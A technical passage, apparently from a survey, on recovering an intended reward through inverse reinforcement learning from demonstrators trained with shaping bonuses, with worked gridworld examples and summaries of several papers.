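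In a better control, a researcher would record copies of the shaped experts, remove F, continue training them on R until their behaviour stopped changing, and record them again. If they still met on purple, the new recordings would show the same convention without any continuing incentive from F. The researcher would then run MAMQL and multi-agent IQ-Learn on equal numbers of recordings from before and after this training. Several independently trained pairs of experts would be necessary, because chance can affect both the experts and the learners.

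If multi-agent IQ-Learn pursued only purple in both cases, the continuing incentive from F would not be the cause. If its agents began collecting their own colour after the additional training, the shaping would very likely have distorted the original result. To rule out the effect of longer training, the researcher could train another set of copies for the same additional time with F still in place.

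The researcher should compare the inferred values of the two kinds of gem as well as the agents' behaviour. Under R, an own-colour gem is worth one sixth as much as a joint visit to purple. MAMQL might infer a ratio of one tenth from the shaped experts, and one sixth from the same experts after further training on R. Its agents could collect both kinds of gem in either case, so the distortion might not show in their behaviour.

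Testing whether the convention itself was responsible would require another group of experts. The researcher could train many pairs on R alone and keep those that learned to meet on purple. If multi-agent IQ-Learn ignored own-colour gems even with these experts, its behaviour would not depend on shaping. If it ignored them only with experts that had once been trained with shaping, including those later trained on R alone, early shaping would have left a lasting effect on the demonstrations.

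## Recovering the intended reward from a demonstrator trained on another

Controls like these require retraining the experts. Someone who has only the recordings has to correct for the shaping afterwards, using whatever they know about F, the designer, or the expert's training.

The detour example, where each move carries a penalty of c for every cell between the agent and the purple gem, is a convenient test of such corrections. A learner should conclude that the agent's own gem is worth 1.

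### Subtracting a known shaping reward

If the designer has published F, the obvious correction is to subtract it from the inferred reward, R-hat. A perfect IRL method recovers R + F, so the remainder should be R.

This works only if R-hat and F are on the same scale. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula for all the rewards that explain an entropy-regularised expert with policy π:

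reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

Here λ is 1/β, as before, and v can be any function of the state. The learner can recover π from the recordings, but not λ. If the learner assumes λ is 1 when it is really 0.1, R-hat is 10(R + F). Subtracting F leaves 10R + 9F, which ranks policies as R + 0.9F does, so nine tenths of the shaping remains.

The table shows what remains in several cases, after rescaling so that R has a weight of 1.

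| Situation | Reward left after subtracting F |
|---|---|
| Correct scale, F at full weight | R |
| R-hat ten times too large | R + 0.9F |
| R-hat ten times too small | R − 9F |
| Correct scale, F at half weight when training ended | R − 0.5F |
| Correct scale, F annealed to zero | R − F |

Over-correction can be worse than leaving the shaping in. Suppose the designer used a penalty of c = 0.1 but annealed it away, and the expert adapted fully to R. Subtracting F then adds a reward of 0.1 per move for each cell between the agent and the purple gem. An agent that forever bumps into a wall four cells from the gem earns 0.4/0.05 = 8, while one that walks straight to the gem earns about 5.7. An agent trained on the corrected reward therefore learns to stay away from the gem, even though the uncorrected reward was right.

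Even if the learner subtracts F correctly, it recovers R only up to potential-based shaping, which is the usual ambiguity. If F is itself potential-based, the learner doesn't need to subtract it. Getting its scale or weight wrong is then harmless in the original environment, because whatever remains of F is also potential-based.

Subtracting F after fitting causes a further problem if the learner's reward function has no term for distance. With c = 0.05, such a learner estimated the value of the agent's own gem as 0.59. Subtracting F leaves that estimate unchanged and adds a reward for distance. It is better to include F in the reward model before fitting the rest. The expert takes 2.4 detours for each direct route, and with F in the model and β known to be 10, this ratio implies a gem value of 1.00.

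Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, tested a similar approach with a simulated robot arm. They built the known task reward into AIRL and used it to infer an unknown preference about how the arm should move, such as a target speed. With demonstrations from a single task, the agent trained alongside the reward learned the right speed, but a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward did not. The inferred preference correlated only 0.18 with the true one.

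With demonstrations from several tasks, the correlation rose to 0.88 on a task the method had not seen. New agents moved at an average speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the experts and 0.32 for agents trained on the task reward alone. Knowing one part of a reward exactly is therefore not always enough to recover the other part from a single task.

Subtraction also cannot undo equilibrium selection. If shaping led two experts in Gems to ignore purple, subtracting F from R-hat does not reveal the value of visiting purple together.

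### Treating the designed reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the reward that the designer wrote instead of from an expert's behaviour. They treat it as evidence about the intended reward and assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. For a shaped expert, the written reward is R + F and the intended one is R. The probability that a designer who wants R writes a particular reward is proportional to

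exp(β × expected return under R of an agent that pursues the written reward).

In this formula, β stands for the designer's skill, not the expert's consistency. Combining the formula with a prior over R gives a probability for each possible value of R.

Suppose that the designer in the detour example chose between penalties of 0.05 and 0.1, and that β is 10. The learner considers only two values for the agent's own gem, 1 and 0.2, and starts by treating them as equally likely. An optimal agent takes the detour if the penalty is 0.05 and the direct route if it is 0.1. If the designer chose 0.05, the learner infers that a value of 1 is about 21 times as likely as 0.2. If the designer chose 0.1, it infers that 0.2 is about 140 times as likely as 1.

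Inverse reward design can correct for a bonus that is harmless in the training environment but would be harmful elsewhere. With the smaller penalty, the learner infers that the designer may not care about distance at all, which matters on a board where a wall blocks the way to purple. But the learner draws the wrong conclusion from a penalty that has already spoiled the behaviour on the training board, because it assumes a competent designer would have avoided that penalty.

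The experiments used a gridworld called Lavaland. The robot was supposed to reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava, but the designer's training board contained only dirt, grass and the target. The written reward therefore provided no evidence about lava. On test boards with 5% lava, a robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled possible intended reward functions and had the robot plan as if each cell had the lowest reward that any of them gave it. This robot entered lava much less often, even when it had no lava detector and the reward depended on 50 raw sensor readings. But it would also avoid an unfamiliar terrain that happened to be valuable.

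The method is of limited use for shaping because it treats designers' mistakes as random, whereas designers add shaping rewards deliberately and systematically. The experiments also assumed a nearly optimal agent, which would not need shaping. A better model would include how a real agent learns from each candidate reward. The learner could then recognise R + F as a sensible choice for a designer whose agent learns nothing from R alone, but this would require simulating training for many possible rewards.

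The method also needs the written reward as an input. In one of their approximations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the written reward with β imaginary demonstrations by an agent that pursues it, then run maximum-entropy IRL on them. A learner that has only real recordings of such an agent, and not the written reward, would just be doing ordinary IRL.

Additional human judgements can supply the information that the shaped expert's recordings lack. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper, describes a method that collects human preferences between the behaviour of an agent trained on the written reward and that of a reference policy. It then lowers the reward for moves that the written version overvalued. A preference for the detour over the direct route would provide the missing evidence, but the person giving it must know what R should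 favour.

### Modelling each demonstrator's errors

When there are several experts, a learner can try to separate what they have in common from their individual errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) proposes a method for this called IRLEED. It assumes that each demonstrator i follows a softmax policy with consistency βᵢ for the reward r + εᵢ, where r is the true reward and εᵢ is that demonstrator's error. The method estimates r, εᵢ and βᵢ from the demonstrations.

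In gridworld tests with five demonstrators, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those of maximum-entropy IRL. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators acted consistently on badly mistaken rewards. However, the researchers drew each demonstrator's errors independently from a zero-mean distribution, so errors in one direction tended to offset errors in the other.

A shaping bonus that all experts share does not average out. The behaviour of expert i depends only on βᵢ(r + εᵢ), so a true reward of R with an error of F for every expert fits the recordings exactly as well as a true reward of R + F with no errors. IRLEED's version for neural networks penalises large errors, so it favours the second explanation.

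Suppose the behaviour of three shaped experts implies values of 0.49, 0.59 and 0.69 for a gem that is really worth 1. The squared errors add up to 0.02 if the learner estimates the true value as 0.59, and to 0.52 if it estimates 1. More experts with the same bonus would only make the learner more certain of 0.59.

Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only one that maximises their likelihood, and they give no guarantee of recovering it. IRLEED would be more useful if the designer had trained the experts with different shaping rewards whose effects roughly cancelled, or had published each expert's F so that the learner could use it as a known part of εᵢ.

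### Varying the environment or the shaping

A second expert with the same reward but a different environment can reduce the ambiguity. For every state and action, the formula above must give the same reward for both experts. Rolland and colleagues prove exactly when these constraints determine the reward up to a constant.

Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, let γ₁ and γ₂ be the discount factors, and let I be the identity matrix. Placing I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side for each action, then stacking the results for all actions, gives a single matrix. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. This is one less than the number of columns because behaviour cannot reveal the constant. In a gridworld with 100 cells and four moves, the matrix has 400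 rows and 200 columns, and its rank must be 199.

The researchers confirmed the result in a gridworld of that size, with experts whose moves went to a random neighbouring cell 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. Using experts with two different discount factors in a single environment also worked. In the earlier example with states A and B, an expert with a discount factor of 0.9 behaved the same under R as under a reward with a potential of 100 in B. Adding an expert with a discount factor of 0.8 would distinguish the two rewards, because it would stay in A under R but move to B under the other reward.

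No number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state, such as the wind, changes independently of the agent's actions. Even so, a learner that observed four experts in a gridworld under different wind patterns recovered a reward that led to the best policy under a new pattern.

If experts are trained with the same heuristic bonus F added to the intended reward R, the learner can recover only R + F, even if the experts meet the rank condition. If the shaping is instead potential-based and uses each expert's own discount factor, the learner recovers R up to a constant.

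Varying a known F between experts can also reveal β, the scale needed for the subtraction. In the detour example, a softmax expert takes 2.4 detours per direct route when the penalty is 0.05, but only 0.04 when it is 0.1. The ratio falls by a factor of about 60 while the difference in shaping between the two routes changes by 0.41, so β is about ln 60 / 0.41, or 10. This assumes that both experts have the same β and have adapted fully to their penalties.

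Variation helps even more when the expert always takes the best action. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies behaviour that is optimal for the sum of a fixed, unknown reward and a known reward that changes. If the learner can choose the environment and the known reward, it can find the unknown one by a kind of binary search. Halving the permitted error then takes only a fixed number of extra demonstrations.

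A designer could use F as the known reward to measure how much an expert values the gem, even though the same kind of penalty misleads an ordinary learner. If the expert takes the detour with a penalty of 0.06, the gem is worth more than 0.996 to it. If it skips the detour with a penalty of 0.07, the gem is worth less than 1.078. When the value is known to lie between 0.5 and 2.5, eight well-chosen penalties locate it to within 0.01.

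However, each measurement requires training another expert. Amin and colleagues also show that, in a fixed environment, the achievable precision depends on how much the available policies differ in the states they visit. With two agents, the designer would have to keep the partner's policy fixed, because a new bonus might otherwise move the pair to a different equilibrium.

### Using bounds on each expert's loss

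A learner doesn't have to assume that any expert is optimal if it has a rough estimate of how far each one falls short. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give the learner an upper bound on each demonstrator's loss, the difference between its return and the best possible one. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's loss is within its bound.

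In the detour example, an expert with a penalty of 0.1 takes the direct route and loses 0.498 under R. A learner that assumes this expert is optimal rules out every value of the agent's own gem above 0.50, including the true one. If the learner instead assumes only that the expert's loss is at most 0.5, it keeps all values from 0 to about 1.00, which include the true value but also values under which skipping the gem would be right. Adding an expert that takes the detour, with a loss bound of zero, rules out the values below 0.50.

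Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees that limit how much the truly optimal policy could lose under any of the remaining rewards. Both guarantees require the bounds to be valid.

The closeness guarantee applies when the experts, or a weighted mixture of them, visit states and take actions about as often as the optimal policy does. The paper scales frequencies and rewards so that each sum to 1, and the possible loss is then at most the total difference between the mixture's frequencies and the optimal policy's, plus the mixture's average bound. A well-trained expert with potential-based shaping can meet this condition because its loss is as small under R as under R + F, but an expert that a heuristic bonus has led far from the optimum does not.

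The coverage guarantee can hold even if no expert is nearly optimal. A reward counts as wrong here if the optimal policy would lose more than a chosen amount δ under it. For each wrong reward, there must be a second reward for which that policy is optimal, and a demonstrator whose loss under the second reward is within δ of the demonstrator's bound. The optimal policy's lead over that demonstrator must also be larger under the wrong reward than under the second one. The demonstrator's loss under the wrong reward then exceeds its bound, so the learner can discard that reward. If every wrong reward can be discarded this way, the optimal policy loses at most δ under all those that remain.

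A gridworld experiment with 20 portals shows why the demonstrators' mistakes need to differ. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's average loss under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, the loss fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

Adding more experts that share a heuristic bonus does little to exclude wrong rewards, even if their bounds are correct. Experts with different bonuses are more likely to satisfy the coverage guarantee, but someone still has to supply valid and fairly tight bounds.

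### Learning from the training history

An expert's training can reveal rewards that its final behaviour does not. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, infer a reward from a sequence of policies recorded during training. They assume that the agent changes its policy in whichever direction increases its expected return fastest:

change in policy parameters = learning rate × gradient of the feature expectations × reward weights.

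The gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would affect each feature expectation. The method, LOGEL, estimates the reward weights that best explain the observed changes. When only recordings of behaviour are available, it first estimates each policy by behavioural cloning and then estimates the learning rates and reward weights in turn.

LOGEL recovered the weights from a policy-gradient learner in a gridworld with five regions of different value. It also succeeded with Q-learning and two other algorithms that do not follow its assumed update rule. A single update was enough when the gradients were accurate. A later paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), also works from recorded behaviour alone, but assumes the learning rate is known.

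The reward that such a method reveals is the one driving the updates at the time. With a heuristic bonus, that is R + F early in training, R + wF during annealing, where w is the current weight, and R once the bonus has gone. Two stages with known weights are enough to separate R from F. If R-hat₁ comes from a stage at full weight and R-hat₂ from one at half weight, then

2 × R-hat₂ − R-hat₁ = 2(R + 0.5F) − (R + F) = R.

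The designer could therefore recover R even from an expert that never trained on R alone. But the two estimates must be on the same scale, and this is uncertain when the learning rate is unknown, because doubling it has the same effect on an update as doubling all the reward weights. The early updates may also be too noisy to use, which is why Ramponi and colleagues started from the tenth in tests with simulated robots.

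Potential-based shaping does not change the exact gradient, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. Once the agent has converged, the gradient is zero and updates contain no information, so a designer using this approach has to save policies while the agent is still improving.

Comparing policies from before and after a change in training can also show how the reward changed, but not the full reward. *IR³* (2026), a method for language models, infers the reward that would explain how training shifted a model away from an earlier version. If the same idea were applied to an expert that converged on R + F and then on R, with the same β and predictable moves, it would recover −F, the effect of removing F, rather than R.

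### Changing how the expert is trained

Designers who train their own experts can avoid much of this work, for example by using only potential-based shaping. This requires more careful design, because the guarantee depends on details such as the discount factor and the potential at the end of an episode.

Potential-based shaping can make success look less rewarding. In Overcooked, the usual shaping bonuses total 17 per soup. If a potential replaced them and there were no discounting, the agents would lose all 17 on delivery, leaving a net reward of 3 instead of 20 for that step. Potential-based shaping can also affect which equilibrium the experts demonstrate.

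Another option is to finish training on R alone and record demonstrations only afterwards. This takes extra training time, because the designer has to continue until the agents' behaviour stops changing, not just until w reaches zero. Agents that already complete the task regularly should have enough reward to learn from, but agents that depend on the bonuses may get worse. Conventions learned in the shaped phase can also survive the extra training.

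Scoring every expert on R takes less work, because the designer only has to add up the task rewards in recorded episodes. *RDA* (2026) defines reward design as using one function to train the policy and another to score the result. The score can identify experts that do badly under R. Combined with an upper limit on the best possible return, it also gives the bound on loss that Kim and colleagues need.

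Small distortions are harder to detect. An 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between success rates of 55% and 60% requires about 1,500 episodes per expert. Scoring also requires a usable R. A gridworld is built with one, but *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that real applications rarely start with a well-defined reward.

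Publishing F takes the designer the least effort. The useful details are its formula, its weight throughout training, the discount factor, the exploration rule and the stage at which the demonstrations were recorded. If F is a neural network, the designer would have to release the network itself. A method that uses F has an advantage over one that uses only behaviour, so researchers would need to report benchmark results for the two separately.
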